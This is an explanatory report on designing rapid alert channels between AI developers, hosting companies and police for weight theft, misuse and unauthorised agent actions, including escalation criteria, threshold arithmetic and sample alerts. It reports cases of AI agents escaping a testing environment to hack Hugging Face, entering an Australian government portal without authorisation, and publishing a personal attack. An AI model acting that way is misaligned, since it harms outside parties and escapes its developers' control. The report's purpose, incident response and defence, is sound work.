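# Rapid alert channels between organisations for AI misuse and model weight theft

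## What an alert channel is and how an alert travels

An alert channel is a standing arrangement by which one organisation can quickly warn others about a specific danger. In finance, energy and health care, companies exchange security warnings through membership bodies called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have weaker arrangements. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop with industry, government and civil society, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that no existing channel consistently carries reports of AI incidents between competing developers. As a result, they write, companies often don't learn of an attack that another company has discovered until it happens to them. This is expert judgement and is not based on a count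 of missed warnings, but the cases of 2026 are consistent with it.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, an engineer on duty at an AI company sees a very large transfer from a server that stores model weights to an outside address that nobody recognises. Model weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model. The transfer could be an intruder copying the weights, or a backup that a colleague set up on Friday and forgot to mention.

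Several outsiders could help, and each would need different facts. Other frontier developers could search their own networks for the same intruder if they had indicators, which are technical traces such as a network address, an account pattern or a file fingerprint. They would not need to know which model was stolen. A cloud or hosting company could freeze the machine holding the stolen copy, but only if the alert included an address or account it could match to a customer. Police could seize hardware and make arrests, but they would need evidence that will hold up in court and a suspect or server within their jurisdiction. A national cyber agency could compare the break-in with others it knows of and warn further targets, so it would want to know how the intruder got in. In the United States that agency is CISA, which has published a voluntary playbook for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities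 in AI systems to it (CISA, 2025). The playbook explains how the information a company shares is protected and what the agency does after receiving it.

The case is invented, but current defences make it plausible. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* explains that level 3 suggests protection that deters criminals but may not stop a state. Gekker and colleagues estimate that level 5, which is meant to withstand attacks by the best-funded states, takes at least five years and government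 help to reach. For some years, then, a developer has to plan for a theft that it fails to prevent.

### Why theft, misuse and agent actions call for different alerts

Weight theft is the copying of model weights out of their owner's control without permission. The owner cannot recall the copy. The thief is then in much the same position as a user of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how such users can run models on their own hardware, where the developer has little view of what they do, and can strip out the safety constraints. At first, though, only one party has the stolen file, in perhaps one or two places, so an alert after theft goes to people who might find the copy or the thief before the file spreads.

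In adversarial distillation, a rival trains a copycat model on the outputs of another company's model, against that company's terms. Gekker and colleagues count this as model theft, but no weights leave the owner, so a hosting company has no stolen file to look for.

Misuse is the use of an AI model by a person or group to do harm, such as hacking or weapons work. As long as the model runs on the developer's own systems, the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Companies do not always promise to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of xAI, another developer, as saying that the company "may" revoke accounts, "may" notify law enforcement and "may"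 temporarily shut a system down, and counts this wording as a weakness. Closing an account does not take back the answers the user already has. The user can also open an account with a competitor an hour later, so both the competitor and the likely victim need to be alerted.

An unauthorised agent action occurs when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, acts on outside systems in a way its developer neither ordered nor permitted. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in July 2026 AI systems at OpenAI broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. A developer can stop the agent by shutting down the machines it runs on, if someone notices. But only the owner of the systems the agent entered can repair them, and the owner may not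 know that anything happened, so the alert has to go to the owner first.

In cases of theft and misuse, the developer's view is also partial. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies a set of escalation criteria to ten real and structured incidents. It identifies a class in which the developer observes the triggering event, such as weights leaving or a model helping with a weapon, but cannot see the later harm because it occurs outside the developer's systems. The victim sees the harm but not its cause, and an alert lets the two combine what they know.

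### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field tend to use the names of several related activities interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these activities by timing, direction and purpose. The Forum is an industry body, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in its sharing agreement. Those companies would have to obey any reporting rules, so they have an interest in the narrow rules the Forum argues for, but the distinction it draws between the activities is sound.

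The Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, for collective learning and prevention. It doesn't need a particular event to trigger it. It requires trust because it depends on reciprocity, and the Forum warns that its value erodes quickly once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage.

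Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The report is made within a defined period after the event. Information goes one way, to the authority, so that it knows what happened and can exercise oversight. A law or an order usually requires the report, though a company can also report voluntarily. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Frontier Model Forum notes that the Forum itself has no role in mandatory reporting.

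Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it once someone has identified it. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, and outside lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies may join.

A rapid alert takes something from each, as the last column of this table sets out.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | Rapid alert |
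|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a defined window | Real time, once someone identifies the incident | As soon as the sender has reason to suspect the danger |
| Direction | Several directions | Usually company to authority | Depends on the case | From whoever knows to whoever can act |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and recovery | To let others limit the harm |

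An alert channel needs the trust and prior agreements of information sharing, a defined trigger like that of incident reporting, and the speed of incident response. If the company in the Sunday case had only a sharing group, its engineer could post the suspicious address for the members, but nobody would have to look before Monday. If it had only a reporting duty, it would notify one authority by the legal deadline, and the hosting company would hear of it only if that authority passed the news on. The Forum similarly writes that a mechanism for receiving reports "is not the same as having the capacity to act on them". If the company had only a response plan, it would lock down its own servers while the copy sat on someone else's.

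Sending the alert and the report as separate messages can reconcile two recommendations that seem to conflict. The Forum wants reporting deadlines that leave room for thorough analysis, since hurried reports tend to be unreliable, while Gekker and colleagues want information sharing to put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. The alert can go out on Sunday, warning that someone may have copied the weights, and the report can follow when investigators know what happened. This arrangement fails if the alert itself triggers a reporting duty, because companies will then rationally limit what they share, the Forum argues.

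### The five stages

Every alert passes through five stages: someone detects the danger, decides to report it, and reaches the recipient, who verifies the message and then acts on it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* describes a 2026 alert that went badly, which makes the stages easy to see.

In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI identified the breach only in August, in a review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face incident. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. Detection took between 32 and 91 days, depending on the exact dates.

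The next step was the decision to notify the affected organisation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company does this immediately once it is confident that it has found something, so the timing depends heavily on when it becomes confident. The Australian government received its notice on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI had identified the breach, and Lehane conceded that the company should have been a lot faster.

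The notice went by e-mail to a public mailbox, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, objected to how it was sent as well as to the delay. An alert has reached its recipient when someone who can act on it has read it, and a sender cannot be sure that will happen with a public mailbox. The remedy is a contact point, a named person or desk that an organisation keeps reachable at all hours to receive and act on alerts. When there are many possible recipients, a hub can help. This is a central body that receives alerts and passes them on, so the sender does not have to call each recipient.

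The recipient of an alert has to verify that the message comes from the company named in it, and then that the danger is real. An unexpected e-mail about an AI agent inside a government portal looks a lot like a phishing attempt, and an official could reasonably delete it. The technical check can also stall. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected exploit attempt, so the company used open-weight models to help.

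At the last stage, the recipient's options depend on what it runs. Gekker and colleagues list them by role. An AI provider can revoke access, isolate the machines that serve a model or restrict what an agent may do. An organisation that has built a model into its products can disable the affected application. The target of an attack may need guidance on detection and on working with police. They add that somebody must have clear authority to take disruptive steps. If a duty officer needs approval from three managers to freeze a customer's server, she may act too late even when the alert arrives in time. In the Australian case, the e-mail came at least 72 days after the breach. By June it was too late to interrupt the agent's access, but the portal's owners could still close the security hole and work out what the agent had opened.

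### The time test

The alert helps only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(reach) + t(verify) + t(act) < T

where T is the time left in which someone can still reduce the harm, and both sides count from the moment the theft, misuse or agent action begins. The first term, t(detect), runs until someone notices. The second, t(decide), covers the sender's own checks and the approvals it needs before it speaks. Then t(reach) lasts until a person able to respond has read or heard the message, t(verify) until that person believes it, and t(act) until the countermeasure takes effect.

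The idea that detection helps only if a response comes in time is older than AI. Betts (1990), writing about buildings in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, pointed out that intrusion detectors protect nothing by themselves, and treated detection, assessment and delay as parts of one system that a planner designs around the response time. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, put the same idea into a formula for computer networks, P > D + R, meaning that a protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. In his example of a jewellery shop, the alarm detects the robbers within a second and they expect the police in 120, so D + R is 121 seconds. The shop is safe if the window glass holds for longer than that, but if the glass offers no protection, the robbers have two minutes to work in.

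Alerts between organisations differ from the shop's alarm in two ways. First, the shop's alarm rings at the police station automatically, whereas a company has to decide to send an alert, which takes t(decide), and then find the right person, which takes t(reach). Second, when model weights are stolen, the break-in may already have happened by the time anyone notices. How much of T remains then depends on how long the thief needs to move the copy, set up hardware and put the model to use.

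Some made-up figures for the Sunday case show how the delays add up. The copying starts at 9 p.m. on Saturday, and the engineer notices six hours later, at 3 a.m. Managers and lawyers take another five hours to agree to send an alert, until 8 a.m. The hosting company's abuse desk opens the message 25 hours after that, at 9 a.m. on Monday. Staff there take three hours to verify it and two to freeze the server, which brings the total to 41 hours. If the thief needs 24 hours to move the copy elsewhere, the freeze comes too late, and it would still have been too late if the lawyers had worked twice as fast. If a contact point had answered the alert within 15 minutes, the total would have been 16.25 hours and the freeze would have come in time.

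The terms also affect one another. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear anything, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI knows. Waiting for the analysis lengthens t(decide) but may shorten t(verify), because the recipient gets better evidence. Alerting immediately does the reverse. Stages can also overlap, in which case the plain sum overstates the delay. For example, a hosting company might freeze a server while it is still checking the message, and release it if the suspicion proves false. One company's alert can also cut t(detect) for another, if its indicators reveal an intruder the second company had not noticed.

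T needs the same care because one event can have several deadlines. For the stolen weights, there may be hours to freeze the only copy and weeks to warn the people the thief means to attack with the model. An alert that arrives on Monday afternoon can be too late to freeze the copy but still early enough to warn those people.

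## When to send an alert and what it should say

The engineer in the Sunday case does not know whether the transfer she noticed is a theft, and if it is, she may never learn what the thief does with the model. This uncertainty makes the trigger, the rule for when a company sends an alert, the hardest part of an alert channel to design.

If a rule requires confirmed harm, a weight theft is typically escalated only after severe and irreversible harm has spread, according to Gomez and Machado in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* Under California's law, for instance, a weight theft mostly becomes reportable only once it has led to harm such as death or injury. How far a danger must have progressed before anyone reports it is one of seven design choices that Wei and Heim (2025) list in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Others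 include who reports, who receives the report and what happens afterwards.

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that a company should send an alert before it has proof of harm if three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and possibly irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The theft of a highly capable model meets all three. If a user asks a chatbot to polish a fraudulent e-mail, the developer can't see the victim, but the case falls short of the criteria because the likely damage is limited and closing the account may be enough.

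### Eight gates and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues built these conditions into a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The threshold for that is higher than for one company warning another, but most of the questions apply to both. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and arrives at one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response. "Alert", which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the field, means that governments pass on information or offer help without a full mobilisation. "Discard" means no international action, though the developer or a national authority may still follow up.

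The assessor first asks whether an AI system helped to cause the incident, and records how confident they are in the answer. A "no" with medium or high confidence ends the assessment. If confidence is low, the incident stays in the process while someone looks for better evidence. The assessor then checks whether the incident is in scope, since some laws exempt military or national security systems. Gomez and colleagues propose no exemptions of their own.

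The third criterion matters most to an alert channel. The assessor escalates at once, without waiting for harm, if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Has a model given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?
- Has someone taken the weights of a model that would add significantly to the risk of misuse once its safeguards are gone, without the developer having confirmed containment?
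- Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents?

The precedent is in public health, where a country must notify the World Health Organization of any smallpox case, however mild the outbreak looks.

If none of these applies, the assessor looks for a pattern (criterion 4). Incidents count as related if they share a root cause and fall within a rolling window. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset. It is about 60 days when different systems are deployed in the same way or affect the same group of users, and about 90 days when the same behaviour appears independently in different models. The assessor then adds up the harm from all the related incidents. A single company can reliably spot only the technical matches. Spotting the others requires a central body that can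 see incidents at several companies, which is a good argument for a hub.

Fifth, the assessor judges severity by checking that the harm belongs to a recognised category, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy, and then rating it on a five-level scale. A rating of 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category leads to escalation.

Milder incidents go on to the sixth criterion, which is spread across borders. The assessor escalates if harm is confirmed in two or more jurisdictions. If harm is still spreading across a border, the assessor escalates when containment needs action in another country or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise chooses an alert. Under the seventh criterion, the assessor also escalates an incident that has stopped spreading but has left permanent damage with consequences elsewhere. The last criterion covers near misses. The assessor chooses an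 alert if the event would have reached level 4 or 5 and its cause could plausibly affect other developers' systems. The assessor discards everything else.

Permanence is difficult to judge in the first hours, so Gomez and colleagues define a variable D, the fraction of the change that nobody can undo. D = 0 means full recovery and D = 1 means none. At first the assessor uses D_ceiling, the highest value consistent with the evidence, and lowers it as facts come in. The assessor estimates D_ceiling separately for four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring society. The reasoning goes back to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when damage may be permanent and better information is coming. In the Sunday case, the copy might sit on one server that a hosting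 company can freeze, but a second copy might exist. D_ceiling for regaining control is therefore 1 until somebody rules out a second copy.

But the flowchart has two faults for the engineer. First, someone can steal weights by ordinary hacking, without the model playing any part in causing the theft. Read literally, the first criterion would exclude such a case before anyone reached the question about stolen weights, so an alert channel should put that question first. Second, the question allows only a yes or no answer. The assessor can record confidence about the AI's role, but not a 10% or 50% chance that a theft took place at all, which is all the engineer has to report at 3 a.m.

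### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues walked ten documented incidents through the flowchart. They escalated five, chose an alert for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severity level 4 |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexual images of real people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
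| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database open | Alert | Near miss that other platforms could repeat |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm among their users | Escalate | Spread across borders, with irreversible harm |
| A coding agent publishes a personal attack on a software maintainer | Alert | A hazard that could become severe at scale |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
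| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to pick targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI's systems had flagged carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with generated content | Escalate | Severity level 4 to 5 for the cluster |
| A linked Russian network plants disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severity level 4 to 5 |

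The flowchart worked best on separate, severe events with a traceable cause, such as the espionage campaign. It also handled the Moltbook case sensibly, because its near-miss criterion picked up a risk that the severity rating didn't reflect. Security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million tokens that could unlock accounts, some belonging to agents with financial permissions. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of being told, so the actual harm rated only level 2 or 3. If criminals had got there first, it could have been level 4 or 5.

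Classification was less reliable elsewhere. The severity scale suits deaths, damage and money, but Gomez and colleagues found it close to useless for psychological harm and manipulation. Their results are also inconsistent in places. They write in one passage that the severity criterion caught the Grok images, but in their results table the images rate level 3 and escalate only because of their spread. They rate the chatbot harm level 4 in the table and lower in the text. They discard the military case under an exclusion, although their framework has no exclusions. If Gomez and colleagues apply their own criteria inconsistently at their desks, two duty officers at different companies will also reach different answers, so a trigger for use at night has to be simpler.

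The Russian campaign exposed a problem with the time windows. Its linked incidents came to light over a long period. If one comes to light after the window on the previous one has closed, the link between them is lost, and there is no procedure for reopening the window. A hub should therefore keep old indicators searchable well beyond 90 days.

The Canadian case is the most relevant to misuse alerts. OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent activity, but did not alert the police because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The flowchart discards the case because the chatbot did not cause the shooting, which is consistent with the flowchart's purpose. An alert channel should instead consider whether the company knew something that somebody else could have used.

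Gomez and colleagues trace such failures to three design patterns in existing rules, and the workshop version of their study, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth. The first is requiring confirmed harm. The second is judging incidents one at a time, so that many small ones are never counted together. The third is setting thresholds in legal language that nobody can test under time pressure. For example, the EU's AI Act refers to an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer cannot determine from a server log. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. For weight theft, one might be any unexplained transfer above a set size from a weight server.

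The fourth pattern is treating a continuing condition as an event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If the existence of such harm were enough to trigger an alert, the alert would never end. Banks face a similar problem with fraud, and they raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. The same approach suits routine misuse. A developer that blocks hundreds of crude hacking requests every day doesn't need to tell anyone, but it would be justified in sending an alert if the number suddenly tripled or a new technique got past its safeguards.

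The test used only ten incidents, which Gomez and colleagues chose to cover many types and to probe difficult cases, so the five escalations can't show how often real incidents would escalate. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently, and they recommend exercises with several organisations. The test was also done on paper, using cases already in the public record, so nobody had to decide at night with only some of the facts. None of the ten was a weight theft, and none set off the immediate trigger, although a variation on the ricin case with confirmed AI help would have. The argument for alerting before harm occurs is logically persuasive, but these cases barely test it.

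### Warning about a dangerous ability before anyone uses it

An alert can also go out before there is any incident, as in coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a scheme proposed in June 2024. A dual-use capability here is something an AI model can do that seriously threatens public safety in the wrong hands and may also help defenders, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. The scheme follows the way security researchers report a software flaw privately, so that others can fix it before the public hears of it.

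An alert involves three roles. The finder discovers a dangerous ability, and may be the developer, an outside evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator, preferably a US government office, collects reports, sorts them and passes on the ones that matter. The defenders can reduce the danger, and they vary with the risk. For an ability to attack power grids, they would include the national cyber agency. For an ability to help design pathogens, they might include companies that make DNA to order.

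In the proposal's invented example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. The agency checks the finding and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then work with the developer, using the model to find and repair weaknesses across several industries. When a hostile state has a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

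The good outcome was written into the story, so it isn't evidence that the scheme works. The division of labour is still useful, because a finder who knows what a model can do may not know who runs the systems at risk. But it suits slow dangers better than fast ones, because alerts take longer to reach recipients when a coordinator sorts them first. That delay is acceptable when defenders have months. If a stolen copy is on a known server, the developer should phone the hosting company directly and tell the hub at the same time.

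Experts interviewed for the proposal complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Vague definitions could lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability for staying silent, which would swamp the coordinator. Other companies might withhold reports for fear that the legal protections wouldn't cover them.

### The case against a low threshold

The Frontier Model Forum argues against broad triggers, mainly because they create noise, which it describes as information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. When a definition is too broad, the few reports that need action are hard to find among the rest. Companies also interpret vague definitions differently, so their reports can't be compared. The Forum therefore wants concrete thresholds, drawn up with the companies that will have to apply them. It would leave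 near misses, false positives and worrying signals to voluntary sharing.

These are good arguments about formal reports to an authority, but they apply less well to an alert, because its recipient may need to act within the hour. The Forum also leaves room for early warnings, since it assigns signals such as a suspicious transfer to voluntary channels. Organisations still lack a way to send these signals quickly without claiming more than they know.

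A high threshold also keeps outsiders from learning about the cases below it, so they can't check whether it is set too high. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold almost all the early evidence of most AI incidents and have the least incentive to report it. A company that sets its own threshold will tend to set it high enough to avoid reports it would rather not make.

One answer is to replace the single threshold with graded alerts, where the sender picks a level and states how sure it is. In a case like the Canadian one, police could have received a low-confidence notice, though it is unknown whether that would have changed anything. Such notices would also give police the names of many harmless people, so even the lowest level needs a fairly high threshold for alerts about individuals. Alerts about machines and files raise this problem less, and senders can use the numbers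 to guide their choice.

### How often an alarm would be real

Here is an illustration with invented figures. A company suffers a real weight theft on 1 day in 1,000. Its monitoring catches 90% of thefts, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Over 1,000 days there will be 0.9 real alarms on average, from the one day with a theft, and 9.99 false ones from the other 999. The probability that an alarm is real is

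P(theft | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

or about 1 in 12. The monitoring is quite good, but thefts are so rare that mistakes on ordinary days outnumber them. If thefts happened on 1 day in 10,000, only about 1 alarm in 112 would be real.

The company would have an alarm roughly every three months. Six such companies sharing every alarm would send about 24 a year, and around two of them would be real. A contact point can handle two messages a month if each takes an hour's work, but not if each requires shutting down a customer.

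Checking alarms raises the share that are real. Suppose someone at the company compares the transfer with the backup schedule and calls the colleague who runs the backups, and this check keeps 90% of the real thefts and clears 95% of the false alarms. If its errors are independent of the monitoring's errors, about 62% of the remaining alarms are real, so a company that called them "confirmed" would still be wrong almost two times in five. A second independent check of the same quality raises the share of real alarms to about 97%. By then, however, the process has missed 27% of all thefts, up from 10% before the checks, and hours have passed.

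Whether an alarm is worth passing on depends on what the recipient will do with it. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, B the loss that the recipient's action prevents if it is, and C the cost of the same action if it isn't. Acting pays when

pB > (1 − p)C

If an alert has a 1 in 12 chance of being real, the benefit of acting on a real alert has to be more than about 11 times the loss from acting on a false one. Spending an hour searching logs is worthwhile if a real alert would save more than about 11 hours of work. Freezing a server, at a cost of $100,000 to an innocent customer, is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss of more than $1.1 million. If the alert has a 97% chance of being real, that threshold falls to about $3,400.

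A stolen frontier model could easily cause more than $1.1 million in damage, so by this calculation a hosting company should freeze the server on the first alarm. It probably won't, because the company and its customer bear the cost of a mistake, while the benefit goes to the developer and future victims. The formula also omits the damage each false alarm does to the credibility of the next alert, which is the Forum's main objection. An early alert should therefore ask for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, unless the sender has already agreed to pay for mistakes.

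### Two levels

This suggests a "heads-up" level for alarms the sender has not yet explained and a "confirmed" level for events that have held up under independent checks.

| | Heads-up | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender has | An alarm with no innocent explanation so far | Evidence from at least two independent checks |
| Chance of a real theft in the illustration | About 1 in 12 | About 29 in 30 |
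| Who decides to send it | The duty officer alone | The duty officer and whoever leads the incident response |
| What the recipient does | Searches logs, saves records, keeps someone ready | Freezes servers, revokes access, warns those at risk |
| How it ends | The sender upgrades or withdraws it by a stated time | The sender declares the incident closed |

The duty officer needs authority to send a heads-up without approval, or the lower alert level saves no time. In the Sunday case, managers and lawyers took until 8 a.m. to agree on an alert, and even with a contact point that answered in 15 minutes, the freeze came 16.25 hours after the copying began. If the engineer had sent a heads-up at 3:30, the hosting company would have read it at 3:45 and finished its three hours of verification by 6:45, before the managers and lawyers had agreed. It would have read the confirmed alert at 8:15 and,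 after two hours to carry out the freeze, stopped the server at 10:15. That is 13.25 hours after the copying began, three hours sooner, with the managers taking just as long to decide.

Withdrawing a false heads-up matters as much as upgrading a real one. If the sender closes every heads-up as "real" or "false", recipients can track how often each company's heads-ups turn out to be real. If the rate is 1 in 10 for one company and 1 in 200 for another, recipients will know how fast to react to each, and the second company will know that its monitoring needs work. Tracking these rates also partly addresses the Forum's worry about inconsistent definitions, because recipients can correct for differences they can measure.

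Alerts about misuse need slightly different grading. A developer can read what a user asked its model to do, but it may not know what the user intended or whether the plan would work. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may type much the same words as a criminal. The sender should therefore give its confidence in each claim separately, rather than one figure for the whole message.

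### Two sample messages

An alert needs at least seven things: what the sender knows, how sure it is, since when, the indicators, the action it asks for, limits on passing the message on, and the time of the next update. The table shows two draft messages, a heads-up from the developer in the Sunday case to a hosting company and a confirmed alert to other AI developers about an account used for misuse. All details are invented, and the network address is one reserved for examples.

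| | Suspected weight theft (heads-up, Sunday 03:30) | Misusing account (confirmed, Thursday 10:00) |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | A server that stores our model weights sent 1.2 terabytes to an address in your network. We have found no approved job that explains it. | A user got our model to write code for breaking into a water company's remote-access system. We have closed the account. |
| How surely | The transfer is certain. Theft is unconfirmed. About 1 in 12 of our past alarms of this kind were real. | The requests are certain, from our records. An actual attack is probable, because the user pasted in replies from the company's system. We do not know who the user is. |
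| Since when | The transfer began on Saturday at 21:00. We noticed at 03:00 and cut the connection at 03:10. | The first request came on Tuesday at 14:20. We closed the account on Thursday at 09:05. |
| Indicators | Destination 203.0.113.45. Transfer times and sizes, and fingerprints of the weight files, are attached. | Two network addresses, the account's sign-up pattern and a fingerprint of the attack program are attached. |
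| Action asked | Save your traffic records, identify the customer and keep someone ready to freeze the machine. If you can, slow its outgoing traffic until our update. Do not contact the customer yet. | Search the last 30 days for these indicators, deal with any match under your own rules and tell us. Do not reveal this message to the user. |
| Limits on passing it on | Your security and legal staff only. | Your security and misuse staff only. You may give the program's fingerprint to firms that protect water systems. |
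| Next update | By 08:00, even if we know nothing new. We will then confirm, withdraw or extend. | Friday at 09:00, or sooner if the user reappears. We have warned the water company separately. |

Standard handling labels can replace the sentences about passing the message on if both sides use the same labels. The theft message doesn't name the model, because the hosting company can find the machine without the name, and other thieves could learn from a leak what to look for. The file fingerprints may not match, because changing a single byte gives a file a new fingerprint, and a careful thief will encrypt the copy. The times and sizes of the transfers are harder to disguise, and the hosting company can compare them with its own records within minutes.

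That comparison is important because a recipient often has only the sender's word. Gomez and colleagues note that in the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic developed the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings, and that outside researchers could not independently check its core claims. If the misuse alert includes indicators, other developers that receive it can search their logs for the two network addresses without having to believe the sender's account, and a match would give them evidence of their own.

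## How a contact network reaches someone who can act at any hour

The heads-up in the Sunday case saves time only if somebody at the hosting company reads it at 3:45 a.m. and can act on it. That person has to be awake or have a phone that will wake them. They need standing authority to act without waiting for a meeting, and enough technical understanding to see why 1.2 terabytes leaving a weight server is odd. They also need a way to check who is calling, and a deputy for when they are ill or on another call.

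Having someone available at every hour is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk continuously takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. A large cloud company probably runs a security desk all night anyway, but a start-up with 30 employees would have to rely on someone on call at home or share a desk with other companies. Police forces have run 24-hour contact points since 1998 and have published some figures on how well they work.

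### The police networks

Police who investigate computer crime often need records from another country. The formal procedure for getting them, mutual legal assistance, is slow. According to slides from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2007), most forms of cooperation took months or years, not minutes.

In 1997 the G8 governments (now the G7, without Russia) agreed on an action plan that called for a contact "available on a twenty-four hour basis", as quoted in a Council of Europe presentation. The network started in March 1998. An official interviewed for Kirk's *Cooperation in fighting cybercrime* (2006) called it "essentially a directory, a way to reach cybercrime experts". It had about 18 members by 2001. By October 2024 it had 101, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024).

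The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, turned the same idea into an obligation. Under Article 35, every country that joins must name a contact point that is available at all hours. By November 2025, 81 countries had one, as the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) records. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024), a guide from the EU agency that links national prosecutors, lists what the contact must be able to do:

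- give technical advice, for example on stopping or tracing an attack;
- get data preserved;
- help to collect evidence and locate suspects, and explain what local law requires.

The contact may do these things itself or have another office do them, as long as it can coordinate with that office quickly. It also needs trained staff and working equipment.

Suppose the address in the Sunday case belongs to a hosting company abroad, and both countries have joined the Convention. The developer reports the theft to the police at home, who go to their own contact point. The officer there looks up the foreign counterpart in the Council of Europe's directory and sends a request to preserve the data, often on a standard template. The counterpart checks the request against local law, then orders the hosting company to keep the data or gets a prosecutor or court to do so. A G8 checklist that the Council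 of Europe hosts describes preservation as "essentially a 'do-not-delete' order". The hosting company does not have to collect anything new, and the requesting country gets the data only after a further lawful request, usually for formal legal assistance.

Thieves tend to route their traffic through several countries. Under Article 30 of the Convention, the country that receives a request preserves its own traffic records and, if the trail leads to a third country, discloses enough for the requesting country to send a request there too. Each additional country adds another wait for an answer.

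This procedure saves evidence but does not stop the thief. A hosting company can keep every log the police ask for while the stolen model keeps running or the thief moves it elsewhere. The developer still has to ask the hosting company directly to freeze the machine, and the police request should go out at the same time.

The Convention also has a provision closer to an alert, Article 26, which lets a country pass on information unasked if it might help another country start an investigation. The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) looked at how the treaty worked in practice and found this option underused. Germany said that it sent or received such information daily, but Estonia, France and Japan were among the countries that used it rarely or never. France did see the point of it, because a list of infected network addresses lets the police contact the service providers,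 who can then warn their customers. The people in this network are used to answering requests, though, and a contact point for AI alerts would also have to get used to sending warnings that nobody has requested.

### Who should hold the phone

Most countries have put the contact in the police. The Council of Europe's *The functioning of 24/7 points of contact for cybercrime* (2009) counted 53 police bodies, six prosecution services and two hybrids in the combined directory of the two networks. Police units usually have more staff, equipment and specialised training, but prosecutors are better placed to carry out a legal request themselves. Norway's contact was a police body with prosecutorial powers, which the paper considered a very efficient solution, although other countries' legal systems may not allow it. Romania named both a police contact and a prosecution contact, which worked well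 there but can produce overlapping requests.

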